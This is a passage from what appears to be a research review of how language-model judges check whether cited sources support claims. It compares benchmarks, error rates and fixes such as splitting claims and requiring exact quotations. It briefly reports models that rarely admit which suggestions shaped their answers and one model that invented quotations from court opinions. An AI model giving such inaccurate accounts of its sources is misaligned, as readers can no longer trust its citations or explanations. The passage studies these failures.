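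Nine of eleven frontier models acknowledged influential suggestions in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5.5 acknowledged 55% of them, but it also credited 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. For GPT-5 mini the figures were 71% and 65%. Asking a model where its answer came from is therefore a poor substitute for the test. (These results concern suggestions from users, and the rates for retrieved documents may differ.)

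Removing the document can also miss cases where the model used it. If a model would have answered "Berlin" anyway, its answer stays the same without the document, even if it took the answer from there the first time. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) therefore holds that faithfulness cannot be observed from inputs and outputs alone. It uses activation patching, which changes a model's internal activity at chosen points to find the components that affect its citations.

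### True claims with useless sources

A bad source arguably does little harm if the claim is true, because the reader still ends up with a correct belief. Also, a fact-checker that draws on a large memory may well be right more often than one that uses only the passages it finds.

The reader can't check the claim from the citation. Someone who follows the link to the photographers at the Eiffel Tower finds no date and has to trust the model, though the citation was supposed to make that unnecessary. A rationale can make this worse by attributing the remembered fact to the page, as GPT-5 may have done with its invented quotations from court opinions.

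A verifier that relies on its memory instead of the source also fails when that memory is wrong. Suppose a model writes 1,000 claims from memory, 900 of them true, and attaches an on-topic but useless source to each. A verifier with the same memory would accept all 1,000, and each would still have a 90% chance of being true, the same as before the check. A verifier that judged only support would reject all 1,000, and the reader would know to look for better sources. Real models don't share every belief, so a second model's memory can add some information, but it probably helps least where both models learned the same popular error.

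Some questions have no answer in the model's memory, or have a misleading one. McKenna and colleagues give the example of a system that answers questions from a company's rulebook. If most companies in the training data allow 25 days of leave, a judge might accept a page about leave as support for "25 days" even though the page gives no number. Wallat and colleagues suggest that the writing model leave out the citation or name "model memory" as the source, so that the reader knows there is no document to consult.

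## How well verifiers agree with human judgments of support

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted the error, so they knew which texts lacked evidence. Ordinary citations have no known correct answers, so researchers compare the verifier's verdicts with those of people who have read the sources. In several studies, researchers attributed many of the disagreements to errors in the human labels.

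### The first benchmarks

In 2023, Yue and colleagues sent new questions to Microsoft's New Bing search engine and labelled 242 pairs of answers and references by hand. Their "extrapolatory" label covers on-topic sources with too little information to verify the answer. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 matched the human label about 85% of the time. Its F1 score was 89.6 for extrapolatory sources and 87.3 for attributable ones, but only 45.0 for contradictory ones, which it most often called attributable. In one case, the answer gave an average salary of $131,930, the source said $132,147, and GPT-4 accepted the citation because the figures were close. New Bing also ran on GPT-4, so the model was judging answers from its own family, which may have affected its score.

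Yue and colleagues also sorted GPT-4's mistakes by cause. Their percentages are consistent with 36 errors: 11 from missing a fine detail such as a date, eight from misunderstanding the labels, five from getting numerical comparisons wrong, and 12 from overlooking context or judging by something other than the reference, possibly the model's own memory.

A year later, Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on examples from four of the seven datasets in *AttributionBench*, which has equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. The model's macro-F1 averaged 77.7% on new items from those four and 81.9% on the other three datasets, which Li and colleagues summarize as "around 80%". The next table shows the published errors as rates, before and after fine-tuning.

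| Dataset | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | 61%, 38% | 24%, 40% |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 61%, 13% | 8%, 23% |
| AttributedQA | 42%, 17% | 7%, 15% |
| LFQA | 44%, 13% | 8%, 19% |
| BEGIN (not in training) | 32%, 22% | 9%, 4% |
| AttrEval-GenSearch (not in training) | 37%, 10% | 9%, 27% |
| HAGRID (not in training) | 50%, 34% | 6%, 10% |

Without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both much too lenient on every dataset. GPT-4's false acceptance rates ranged from 28% to 66% when it answered without step-by-step reasoning. Fine-tuning lowered GPT-3.5's false acceptances on all seven datasets but raised its false rejections on six. Total errors still fell on all seven, so the model became more accurate as well as stricter.

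To find out why GPT-3.5 failed, Li and colleagues read 321 of its errors, made with step-by-step reasoning and no fine-tuning:

- 66.0% came from insensitivity to fine detail. For instance, GPT-3.5 accepted a source saying that a party leader "fell out of favor with the regime" as support for the claim that he became a traitor.
- 15.6% involved missing information or an unclear reference. One source said that "Pickler" and her partner had won season 16 of *Dancing with the Stars*. The annotators decided that this didn't support a claim about Kellie Pickler, and GPT-3.5 decided that it did.
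- 11.2% were problems with the label itself. Annotators had often seen a whole web page, while the model received only an extract.
- The remaining 7% or so included errors with numbers, logic and common sense.

This analysis has no separate category for topical mention. In the first group, GPT-3.5 overlooked a detail of the claim in 43% of false acceptances and drew a connection that the source didn't justify in 41%. Either error could occur whether the source only mentions the topic or supports nearly all of the claim. The sample contained equal numbers of false acceptances and false rejections from most of the datasets, so these percentages don't describe the model's errors in ordinary use.

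### Human and LLM judges at TREC

A much larger comparison came from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where NIST and outside researchers test search systems on shared tasks. In its 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, systems had to find passages and write answers that cited them. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compared GPT-4o with NIST's human judges on 10,907 pairs of answer sentences and passages from 45 sets of answers to 36 queries. To save money, they checked only the first passage each sentence cited.

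The labels were full support, partial support and no support. For 22 of the queries, the human judges worked from scratch. They gave the same label as GPT-4o 56% of the time:

| | GPT-4o: none | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: none | 13.7% | 15.1% | 5.9% |
| Human: partial | 2.8% | 11.9% | 9.8% |
| Human: full | 1.5% | 8.9% | 30.4% |

Cohen's kappa for this table is about 0.33. GPT-4o was more lenient than the human judges, giving a higher label in 31% of all pairs and a lower one in 13%. If only full support counts, GPT-4o's false acceptance and false rejection rates are both about 26%. If partial support also counts, it accepted 61% of the passages that the human judges had rejected, and rejected only 7% of those they had accepted.

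Most of the leniency is therefore at the boundary between no support and partial support, where topical mention belongs. Thakur and colleagues report that GPT-4o sometimes gave "partial support" when a passage shared a theme with the sentence but supported none of it. The label definitions may have contributed, because "no support" was defined for passages that were "completely irrelevant" and supported no part of the sentence. A passage that is on topic but supports none of the sentence doesn't quite fit any of the three labels.

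For the other 14 queries, the human judges saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Thakur and colleagues think the judges mostly kept the label unless it was a mistake. But people who see a suggested answer tend to favour it, and the queries also differed, so the increase doesn't show that the edited labels were more accurate.

They then had another person re-examine 537 of the disagreements without seeing either label. In the disagreements from the first 22 queries, this third judge matched GPT-4o 51% of the time and the original human judge 31% of the time. Suppose that the third judge would also have agreed with every label that the other two shared. GPT-4o would then match the third judge on about 78% of all pairs, and the original judges would match on about 70%. The third judge chose "full support" for half of the disputed pairs, whereas the original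 judges had chosen "no support" for 47% of them. Some of GPT-4o's apparent false acceptances were probably human false rejections, made by people who missed a sentence in the middle or at the end of a long passage. The human judges also made the opposite mistake, and Thakur and colleagues suspect that they sometimes relied on their own knowledge of the topic. (One extra judge is weak grounds for deciding who was right, and that judge disagreed with GPT-4o nearly half the time.)

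Humans and GPT-4o agreed more about which systems cited well than about single answers because averaging hides many errors, as it did with the relevance labels discussed earlier. When Thakur and colleagues averaged the labels for each system and ranked the systems, the rank correlation between human and GPT-4o scores was 0.79 to 0.89, compared with 0.47 to 0.67 for single answers.

### Doubtful labels and changed rankings

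A verifier can lose points for a correct answer when the human label is wrong. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this affects comparisons between models. Four LLMs checked 1,749 claims from 14 fact-checking datasets. People re-examined a claim when a model disagreed with the original label and three LLM judges approved the model's reasoning. Of the 344 claims they re-examined, 117 had a wrong label (6.7% of the whole set) and 159 were ambiguous (9.1%).

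They divided the ambiguous claims into four main types:

- contextual (38%): the document gives incomplete or indirect information, such as a surname when the claim has the full name;
- linguistic (30%): a word or sentence has more than one reasonable meaning;
- knowledge (20%): the claim follows only with an outside fact, such as that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United;
- numerical (10%): the verdict depends on rounding, as with 1,000.3 and 1,000.

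Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous claims moved MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, from second place to fifth among nine models. Its macro-F1 rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but that of OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4. The two best models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with each other on 85% of the cleaned claims but only 69% of the ambiguous ones.

The cleaning method probably exaggerates the change in ranking. People re-examined only the claims where an LLM had disagreed with the label, so the corrections could only help models that make the same judgments as those LLMs. Seo and colleagues left the four LLMs out of the ranking, but other general models are likely to resemble them more than MiniCheck does. The same selection explains why o1 scored only 9.4 on the ambiguous claims, far worse than guessing, which Seo and colleagues call unintuitive. By design,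 these were claims on which capable models had rejected the original label.

The cleaning also raised the number of supported claims from 872 to 897 and reduced the number of unsupported ones from 869 to 693. Most of the doubtful labels were therefore "not supported", as in the TREC data, so false acceptance rates based on the original labels are probably too high. However, lenient LLMs would also be less likely to flag a human label that was too lenient.

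Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, object to asking annotators only whether a source supports a sentence. A film script may correctly state Newton's law of inertia and so support a sentence about it, but a physics textbook would be a better source. They had three annotators rate the citations in 1,200 AI-written answers on a scale of 1 to 5, and showed them all the retrieved passages, not only the cited ones. Agreement was good, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.77.

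Older automatic scores matched these ratings poorly. For single statements, Yue and colleagues' labels, applied by GPT-4o, had a correlation of 0.45 with the human ratings, compared with 0.73 for Xu and colleagues' metric. The ratings also reflected credibility and redundancy, so the lower correlation doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4o misjudged support. About four in ten of the citation changes that annotators suggested were meant to improve credibility or reduce redundancy, for example by replacing a source with a more credible one.

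Xu and colleagues tried giving extrapolatory sources half a point instead of none, on the assumption that an on-topic source deserves some credit. With GPT-4o, this did not bring the scores closer to human judgments of the citations. The correlation stayed the same for statements and fell from 0.22 to 0.13 for whole answers.

### Eight judges on one edited report

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tests eight LLM judges on 624 pairs of claims and sources. The pairs come from one long report on 25 subjects, from Amtrak to Antarctic penguins, which the researchers generated with citations to live web pages. They then edited about 60% of the claims to introduce 19 kinds of error, including wrong dates, reversed causes, exaggerations and citations to a page on the wrong subject. For every pair, each judge answered separately whether the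 source was relevant to the claim and whether it supported the facts in the claim.

One edited claim is that the Taylor series is a finite sum, and its cited source is a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant but defines the series as an infinite sum, so the correct answers are yes for relevance and no for support. In the reference labels, 79.3% of the sources are relevant, but only 18.4% support their claims. At least 380 of the 624 claim-source pairs therefore have a source that is relevant but doesn't support the claim.

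The first two columns of results give F1 (for "yes" answers) and Cohen's kappa. The last two are approximate rates for the support question, calculated from those scores and the number of supported claims.

| Judge | Relevance: F1, kappa | Support: F1, kappa | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.908, 0.636 | 0.710, 0.649 | 5% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.866, 0.551 | 0.750, 0.701 | 3% | 32% |
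| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.888, 0.542 | 0.671, 0.580 | 14% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.851, 0.523 | 0.649, 0.590 | 2% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.819, 0.463 | 0.670, 0.615 | 2% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.823, 0.461 | 0.724, 0.653 | 10% | 19% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.746, 0.343 | 0.708, 0.632 | 11% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.700, 0.322 | 0.726, 0.675 | 2% | 37% |

The differences in F1 for support are small enough to be due to chance, and price did not predict quality well. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B had almost equal F1 scores but made very different mistakes. GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 71 unsupported claims and rejected 21 supported ones, while GPT-OSS-120B accepted about 12 and rejected 54.

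Leung and colleagues conclude that judges rarely accept an altered claim and that their main problem is rejecting good citations. On average, the judges rejected about 86% of the claims with the subtlest edits, such as a wrong attribution or an understatement, and nearly all of those that were the opposite of the truth. The conclusion holds for error rates, since every judge's false rejection rate is higher than its false acceptance rate. But GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite each made more false acceptances than false rejections in total, because unsupported claims were more than four times as common as supported ones.

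The relevance prompt asks both whether the page discusses the same subject and whether it provides "supporting information for the claims". A judge that applies the second part will call the calculus textbook irrelevant. All eight judges accepted fewer sources as relevant than the reference labels did, from 43% for Sonnet 4.6 to 72% for GPT-5.4-mini. Leung and colleagues name this overlap between topic and support as the most frequent cause of disagreement about relevance. A judge with a low relevance score may therefore have recognised the subject but applied the stricter requirement of support.

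### Labels that began with LLM judges

The reference labels began as verdicts from six LLMs, which labelled every pair before a human reviewer checked the results. The models disagreed on 378 of the 1,248 decisions, 263 about relevance and 115 about support, and the reviewer settled these. In 44% of the disagreements only one model differed from the rest, and in 12% the models split evenly. On the disputed support decisions, individual models matched the reviewer between 43% and 67% of the time, so none reliably predicted the reviewer's decision.

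The ranking of the eight judges changed on these disputed cases. Opus 4.6's F1 for support fell from 0.750 to 0.672, while GPT-5.4-mini's rose from 0.671 to 0.780. A judge can score higher on harder cases because F1 for "yes" answers tends to be higher when more of the right answers are "yes". If supported claims are more common among the disputed cases, a lenient judge has an advantage there.

When the six models agreed, the reviewer confirmed the verdict. An error shared by all six could have survived this check, and two of the six, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4.6, were also among the eight judges under test. Data from another project suggests such errors are uncommon. *A²Search* (2025) trained a model to answer ambiguous questions and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and o4-mini to check whether retrieved evidence supported each candidate answer. People agreed with 64% of the "supported"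 verdicts from at least one verifier, 79% of those from at least two, 96% of those from at least three, and 99% of those from all four.

Based on these figures, when only one of the four verifiers accepted an answer, people considered it supported only about 38% of the time. But requiring all four to accept would discard about three-quarters of the answers that people considered supported and at least one verifier accepted.

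Shared errors also can't explain the low false acceptance rates in the study by Leung and colleagues. Opus 4.6 accepted only about 92 of the 624 pairs. Even if all of those acceptances were wrong, its false acceptance rate would be about 15%. The labels are less reliable for measuring false rejection, because that rate depends on just 115 supported claims. All the results come from a single report, so they may depend on how it was written and which pages it cited.

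### Contradiction and silence

In Verma's study of legal citations, Opus 4.6 was far too lenient with court opinions, although it was rather too strict on the edited report. With the original prompt, it accepted 63.5% of the wrong pages and rejected only 4.1% of the valid citations.

One possible explanation is that most of the edits make a claim contradict its source, while a wrong page neither supports nor contradicts the claim. A judge can point to a contradiction, such as "finite" against "infinite", but it has to read the whole page to establish that supporting evidence is missing.

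The results of Yue and colleagues count against this. GPT-4 did much worse on contradictory sources than on extrapolatory ones, both with real answers from New Bing and with artificial examples. On the artificial examples, its F1 scores were 23.2 for contradictory sources and 61.5 for extrapolatory ones. However, many of the artificial contradictions replaced one name with another of the same type, so nearly every word of the claim still matched the source. A manual check of 50 artificial examples also confirmed only 84% of the labels. Later models may be better than GPT-4 at recognizing near misses.

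Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* They generated questions, answers and citations from a database of facts, then altered the facts behind the citations. To make a citation contradictory, they replaced the answer with another of the same type. To make one irrelevant, they kept the subject and replaced the other facts, so the text still mentions the right person or thing. To make one only partially supportive, they deleted some of the facts needed. The table gives F1 scores for models given no worked examples.

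| Model | Contradictory | Irrelevant | Partial support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.745 | 0.473 | 0.456 |
| GPT-4o | 0.598 | 0.626 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.632 | 0.703 | 0.297 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.701 | 0.471 | 0.266 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.547 | 0.609 | 0.168 |

GPT-4 and Qwen did better on contradictions, as the explanation predicts, but the other three models did better on irrelevant texts. F1 also penalises a model for calling an irrelevant text contradictory, even though the model was correct to reject it. So the table doesn't show how often the models falsely accepted each kind of text.

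Hu and colleagues found that partial support was the hardest category for every model, and that models often labelled partially supporting citations as full support. In a separate test on 200 of these citations, GPT-4 judged that they supported 84% of the individual facts in the answers, while human annotators put the figure at 58%. Hu and colleagues attribute many of the errors to shared keywords. When the question was about a video game's soundtrack, for example, models often accepted a citation that only named the game's designer, because it mentioned the same game.

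The edited report also contains silent sources, though Leung and colleagues don't report results for them separately. If they edited 60% of the claims, about 250 pairs remained unedited. Only 115 pairs have a supporting source, so at least 135 unedited claims cite a page that doesn't support them, and in most of these cases the page is probably silent. Opus 4.6 accepted about 14 unsupported claims of all kinds. Even if all 14 were in this group, it accepted no more than about 11% of them. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the limit is about 7%, compared with the 44% of wrong pages it accepted in court opinions. (For the lenient GPT-5.4-mini the limit is 53%, which excludes very little.)

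Silence alone therefore doesn't explain the difference, at least for the stricter judges, and the kind of silence may matter more. If a web page about penguins omits the population figure in a claim, the judge only has to look for a number. The wrong page of a court opinion may be harder to judge because it concerns the same parties and often a related legal point, and the claim may be a general principle that a generous reader could find in almost any paragraph.

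### A model's threshold for accepting a citation

The two studies also had the models apply different standards. Leung and colleagues instructed the judge in their support prompt to fail a claim if the facts were "contradicted, missing, or unverifiable". Verma's original prompt was looser and allowed implicit support.

The measure d′ (a judge's ability to tell good citations from bad) helps to compare them. For Opus 4.6, d′ is about 2.4 on the edited report and 1.4 on the court opinions. The report was therefore easier, and Opus was also much readier to reject. Two hypothetical cases show how much each factor matters:

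- If Opus had rejected valid legal citations as readily as it rejected supported claims in the report, with no improvement in its ability to tell them apart, its false acceptance rate for wrong pages would have been about 18% instead of 63.5%.
- If the wrong pages had been as easy to detect as the errors in the report, but Opus had still rejected only 4.1% of valid citations, the rate would have been about 26%.

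Either change would remove most of the difference. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro follow the same pattern. Sonnet's d′ is 2.3 on the report and 1.3 on the opinions, and Gemini's is 2.2 and 1.4. These calculations treat all the errors in each set as the same kind, although the report's errors include both subtle understatements and claims about the wrong subject.

Some of the apparent strictness may come from what researchers count as a correct citation. *CiteVerifier* (Wojtasik, Dolega and Piasecki, 2025) tested models on answers that often needed two documents for full support. Llama 3.1 70B accepted 84% of the correct citations when it saw all the cited documents together, but only 49% when it saw one document at a time and each still counted as a correct citation. The prompts also differed, but a judge that requires full support should reject a document that supports only half of a sentence,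 so many of those rejections were right by that standard.

Wojtasik and colleagues also broke the support in three ways: altering the answer, removing a needed document, and replacing it with another on a similar topic. GPT-4o wrongly accepted 15% of the broken citations and Llama 3.1 70B accepted 13%. They published only these combined figures, so the effects of contradiction, silence and topical distraction can't be compared on the same sentences.

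## Tests of changes meant to make verifiers check support

Any verifier can accept fewer bad texts by accepting fewer texts overall. A change is useful if it lowers false acceptance by more than a stricter threshold would, as Verma's page-grounded prompt did for most models on court opinions. Many tests of other changes report only overall accuracy, which doesn't show whether a drop in false acceptances came with a rise in false rejections.

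### Splitting a claim into facts

In claim decomposition, a model breaks a claim into small facts and a verifier judges each one separately. The claim passes only if every fact does. The claim about the Orrin Bridge contains three:

| Fact | Paint passage | Ribbon passage | Trams passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931 | No | Yes | Yes |
| It carried trams | No | No | Yes |
| No bridge in its county had carried them before | No | No | Yes |

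A judge that reads the claim as a whole may accept the ribbon passage because it confirms the date. Checking each fact separately shows that the passage doesn't mention the trams. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the same mistake. When the model treated a multi-part claim as a single unit, it tended to accept the claim on partial evidence.

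Splitting the claim helps less with the paint passage. The judge still has to distinguish 1931 litres of paint from a date, and the passage contains a larger share of the first fact's words than of the full claim's.

Splitting also creates more chances to reject a good source. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 20% of unsupported facts and wrongly rejects 5% of supported ones, and that its errors are independent. It would accept the ribbon passage, which lacks two of the three facts, about 4% of the time. It would accept a passage that lacked one fact 18% of the time, and it would reject the trams passage, which supports all three, 14% of the time. In practice the errors are probably correlated because all the verdicts concern the same passage, which would make the benefit smaller.

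The experimental results are mixed. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims and had Qwen3-14B judge whether the rumours were true. Splitting significantly improved accuracy only when each smaller claim came with evidence that human annotators had picked out for it. When the prompt repeated all the evidence after every smaller claim, accuracy didn't improve and often fell.

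A citation checker usually has one source for the whole sentence, so it is closer to the second case. The first case also gives the model much of the answer, because an annotator has already found the sentence that proves the fact. The test of whole rumours left out the unverified ones, so it can't show whether splitting helps a model reject evidence that neither supports nor contradicts a claim.

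*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compares two ways for LLM judges to decide whether a reference supports an answer. The judges either split the answer into parts and checked each one or judged the answer as a whole, using similarly detailed prompts. Splitting did worse for every judge on two of the three datasets. For example, GPT-4.1's accuracy on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, was 56.5% with splitting and 72.0% without.

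That result has little bearing on citations. The difficult answers in those two datasets were correct but left out half of the reference, and Zhang's labels counted the omission as a fault. A cited source can support a sentence even if it says far more than the sentence does. The third dataset, TruthfulQA, is more relevant because its wrong answers are mostly misconceptions that the reference contradicts. There, splitting raised accuracy from 94.5% to 97.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 93.0% to 96.3% for Gemini Flash Lite, with slightly fewer tokens. The gains for Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1 were a point or less and could be due to chance. The supported answers were exact copies of the reference, so the test provides almost no evidence about false rejection of ordinary paraphrases.

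*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that verifiers such as a 7-billion-parameter Llama model don't do best when claims are split into the smallest possible facts. Splitting more finely also takes more calls when each fact is checked separately. *MiniCheck* (2024) counted 26 to 41 facts in a biography of 110 to 150 words, so checking each against five documents takes 130 to 205 verdicts.

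Splitting a claim can even cause a false acceptance by losing part of its meaning. "The ferry closed because the Orrin Bridge opened" might become "the ferry closed" and "the Orrin Bridge opened". A source could support both without supporting the causal link. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees a split preserves truth. The survey is more positive about arithmetic, citing VeriFin, a system that uses a logic solver to check financial claims against filed data. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the baselines accepted 6 to 92.

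### Sub-checks in one call

Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, put the splitting inside a single prompt, which avoids the extra calls. They work at the job-search company Indeed, where a judge checks AI-written text about job seekers against their résumés. The older prompt asked whether the claims in the text were accurate and requested a brief analysis. The new one has three steps:

1. List each specific claim, such as "5 years of Python experience".
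2. Look for evidence in the résumé and mark the claim as verified, fabricated or not found.
3. Answer yes if every claim is verified and no if any is fabricated.

The published prompt is abbreviated and has no rule for a list that mixes verified claims with claims marked "not found". It defines "fabricated" as having no supporting evidence and "not found" as impossible to check. A judge could easily confuse the two when a résumé doesn't mention what is claimed.

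With GPT-4.1-mini and about 476 human-labelled examples per criterion, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 88.1% for claims about the job seeker and from 79.2% to 89.2% for the relevance of the skills mentioned. Two other criteria gained 2.5 and 0.2 points. But accuracy fell from 95.6% to 82.1% for job details and from 100% to 91.4% for logical plausibility. Qi and colleagues attribute these drops to outdated labels, and a review confirmed that 67 examples had such labels. The drops amount to about 64 and 41 verdicts, or 105 in total, so the 67 examples could explain all of them only if at least 38 had outdated labels on both criteria. Some of the unexplained verdicts may be new false rejections, but the study doesn't report false rejections and false acceptances separately.

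VERDI is mainly meant to estimate when a verdict is wrong. It measures how many reasoning steps agree with the verdict, how one-sided the findings on the individual claims are, and how many of the judge's quotations occur in the source. On 500 claims from FEVER, the Wikipedia dataset, VERDI gave a correct verdict from GPT-4.1-mini a higher confidence score than a wrong one 74% of the time. Using the model's own token probabilities as the score gave 52%, close to guessing. Every claim in this test came with evidence that settled it, so the result may not carry over to passages that only mention the topic.

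The agreement measure can also make a correct rejection of partial support look doubtful. If a résumé supports two claims out of three, the right verdict is no, but two of the three steps point towards yes. Conversely, many wrong verdicts looked reliable. In 59% of the errors on FEVER, at least 80% of the steps agreed with the wrong verdict.

### Requiring an exact quotation

A developer can also make the judge quote the words it relies on, then have a program search the source for them. This catches invented evidence, such as the sentence that GPT-5 attributed to the wrong page in the casino case.

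The search doesn't check whether a real quotation bears on the claim. A judge that accepts the paint passage can quote "1931 litres of green paint" and pass. A cut-off quotation also passes. If a source reads "The council denied that the Orrin Bridge opened in 1931", the last six words match exactly, even though the source gives no evidence that the bridge opened that year.

An exact search also fails many honest quotations. *TenetBench* (2026) tests whether models' answers break professional codes of ethics, and its judge must quote the offending words from the answer. Of 1,343 quotations:

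- about 837 matched exactly;
- 288 matched once the program ignored formatting symbols;
- 133 were shortened or reordered;
- 85 did not occur in the answer at all.

An exact search would have flagged 506 quotations, but only 85 of them (17%) were absent. A developer who used it to reject verdicts would throw out about five usable quotations for every invented one.

A looser search can instead accept altered quotations. VERDI counts a quotation as real if at least 80% of its words overlap with the source. A ten-word quotation with one word changed would pass, even if the changed word was a date or "not".

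Quotations can also contain legitimate changes, so Liu and colleagues instructed their legal search agents to search for short, distinctive phrases, leave out words in square brackets, and confirm that the match is on the cited page. GPT-5 caught nearly all the altered quotations, but it isn't clear how much the instructions contributed.

Pavlíček and colleagues built a search procedure that answers a chain of questions and requires a quotation, checked by the program, before it uses each answer in the next search. Its accuracy was 14 to 23 points lower than that of a single search. The quotation check is only one possible cause. The procedure also had a longer judge prompt and an additional rule, and the scoring counted a claim as wrong if any step failed, even when the judge had reached a verdict. None of these results comes from a fair test, which would add the quotation requirement to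 an otherwise unchanged judge and count both kinds of error.

### A verdict for insufficient evidence

A judge that can answer only "supported" or "refuted" has no correct option when a passage neither supports nor refutes the claim. Adding "not enough information" provides one, but the judge may not choose it when it applies.

Pavlíček and colleagues' judge, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model, could answer "not enough information" throughout. This was the right answer for 65 of their Wikipedia claims. The judge first received passages from a small collection built for the test. It was wrong on one of the 39 claims for which the collection contained nothing on the subject, but on 15 of the 26 for which the collection contained evidence about a closely related claim.

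They then let the system search all of Wikipedia, which has pages on the subject of every claim. Correct answers on the same 65 claims fell from 49 to 14. In 48 of the 51 errors, the judge returned "supported" or "refuted" (the other three were technical failures). This comes close to showing directly that the judge mistakes topical mention for evidence, because the claims and the judge stayed the same while on-topic text became available. Some of the errors may be correct verdicts, if Wikipedia contains evidence that the annotators missed. The study also doesn't give the number of "supported" verdicts among the 48, so we can't calculate a false acceptance rate from them.

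Rules that overrode the judge's verdict removed more correct verdicts than they produced. In the small collections, validation rules changed 24 verdicts to "not enough information", of which ten had been right and only five became right. The worst rule sent claims about what someone said to a second review, which removed seven correct verdicts and fixed one error. It looked for reporting verbs and counted "goes" as one, so it also sent a claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states" to review. When ten judges from eight model families read identical evidence, the other rules removed 57 correct verdicts and produced 22.

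### Entailment models and LLMs on scientific claims

*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) compared an entailment model with three small open LLMs on 2,035 scientific and clinical claims. Every model received the same five sentences from a paper and could answer "support", "contradict" or "not enough evidence". The study also tested a combination that answers "support" or "contradict" only if the entailment model and an LLM agree, and otherwise answers "not enough evidence".

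The published counts and scores give these approximate rates:

| Verifier | Insufficient evidence recognised | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa entailment model | 5% | 39% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 8% | 26% |
| Qwen3 8B | 96% | 3% | 37% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 20% | 18% |
| Llama and DeBERTa | 96% | 4% | 42% |
| Qwen3 and DeBERTa | 97% | 2% | 51% |
| Mistral and DeBERTa | 88% | 10% | 38% |

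The entailment model's 5% is mostly a product of how the researchers combined its outputs. For each sentence, the model gives a probability of entailment, contradiction and neutrality. They added up the entailment and contradiction probabilities, weighted by each sentence's relevance, and ignored the neutral ones:

support score = entailment / (entailment + contradiction)

The verdict was "support" for scores of 0.52 or above and "contradict" for scores of 0.48 or below, which left a narrow band for "not enough evidence". For one claim, 97% of the weighted probability was neutral, but the remaining 3% leaned slightly towards entailment, so the score was 0.551 and the verdict was "support". The researchers had chosen the method and the 0.52 threshold using claims that all had a supporting or contradicting source, so "not enough evidence" always counted as an error. The result is therefore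 weak evidence against entailment models in general.

The LLMs did much better, but Qwen3 had the highest false rejection rate of the three along with its low false acceptance rate. Some of its rejections may have been right, because the five sentences didn't always include the evidence. In a separate set of 166 claims used for tuning, the search found none of the marked evidence for about 6% of the claims.

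Requiring agreement cut false acceptances by a quarter to a half and raised false rejections by 14 to 20 points. It did not make the models better at telling good sources from bad. Their d′, which measures that ability, fell from 2.0 to 1.9 for Llama, from 2.2 to 2.0 for Qwen3 and from 1.8 to 1.6 for Mistral. A better-designed entailment component might change this. All the claims with insufficient evidence came from one dataset and all the contradicted ones from another, so the models may also have responded partly to differences in style or subject.

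Some published systems include an insufficient-evidence verdict whose effect has not been tested separately. In *LLM-as-an-Improver*, Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026) give a prompt for checking programs and reasoning that calls for a verdict of "unknown" when evidence is missing or ambiguous. Their software also changes any verdict without a valid citation to "unknown". They tested the whole method, which repairs and reselects answers, but did not test these "unknown" rules separately.

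In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) used GPT-4.1-nano, with a prompt "restricted to propositional support", to check encyclopedia articles that other models had written from memory. The judge labeled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. In GPT-5-mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, it labeled 1.2% of claims as refuted and 30.5% as lacking enough evidence, two groups that a yes-or-no scheme would have merged. One human annotator agreed with roughly nine in ten of the "supported" and "insufficient" verdicts, but that agreement can't show what the wording of the prompt contributed.

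### Training on near misses

*MiniCheck* addresses the problem in the training data, by creating documents that stay on topic but lack one necessary piece of evidence. GPT-3.5 first splits a claim into facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish it only in combination, then writes a document containing all the sentences. For the fact that the Orrin Bridge opened in 1931, the pair might be:

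- "The Orrin Bridge opened in the same year as the county's first cinema."
- "The county's first cinema opened in 1931."

GPT-4 then rewrites the document without one of the two. If the cinema's date is missing, the new document still discusses the bridge's opening but no longer gives the year. The new document is a negative example for the full claim and a positive one for the part about trams. Because the same document gets both labels, a model can't do well in training by recognising the topic. A second method deletes sentences from documents that people wrote.

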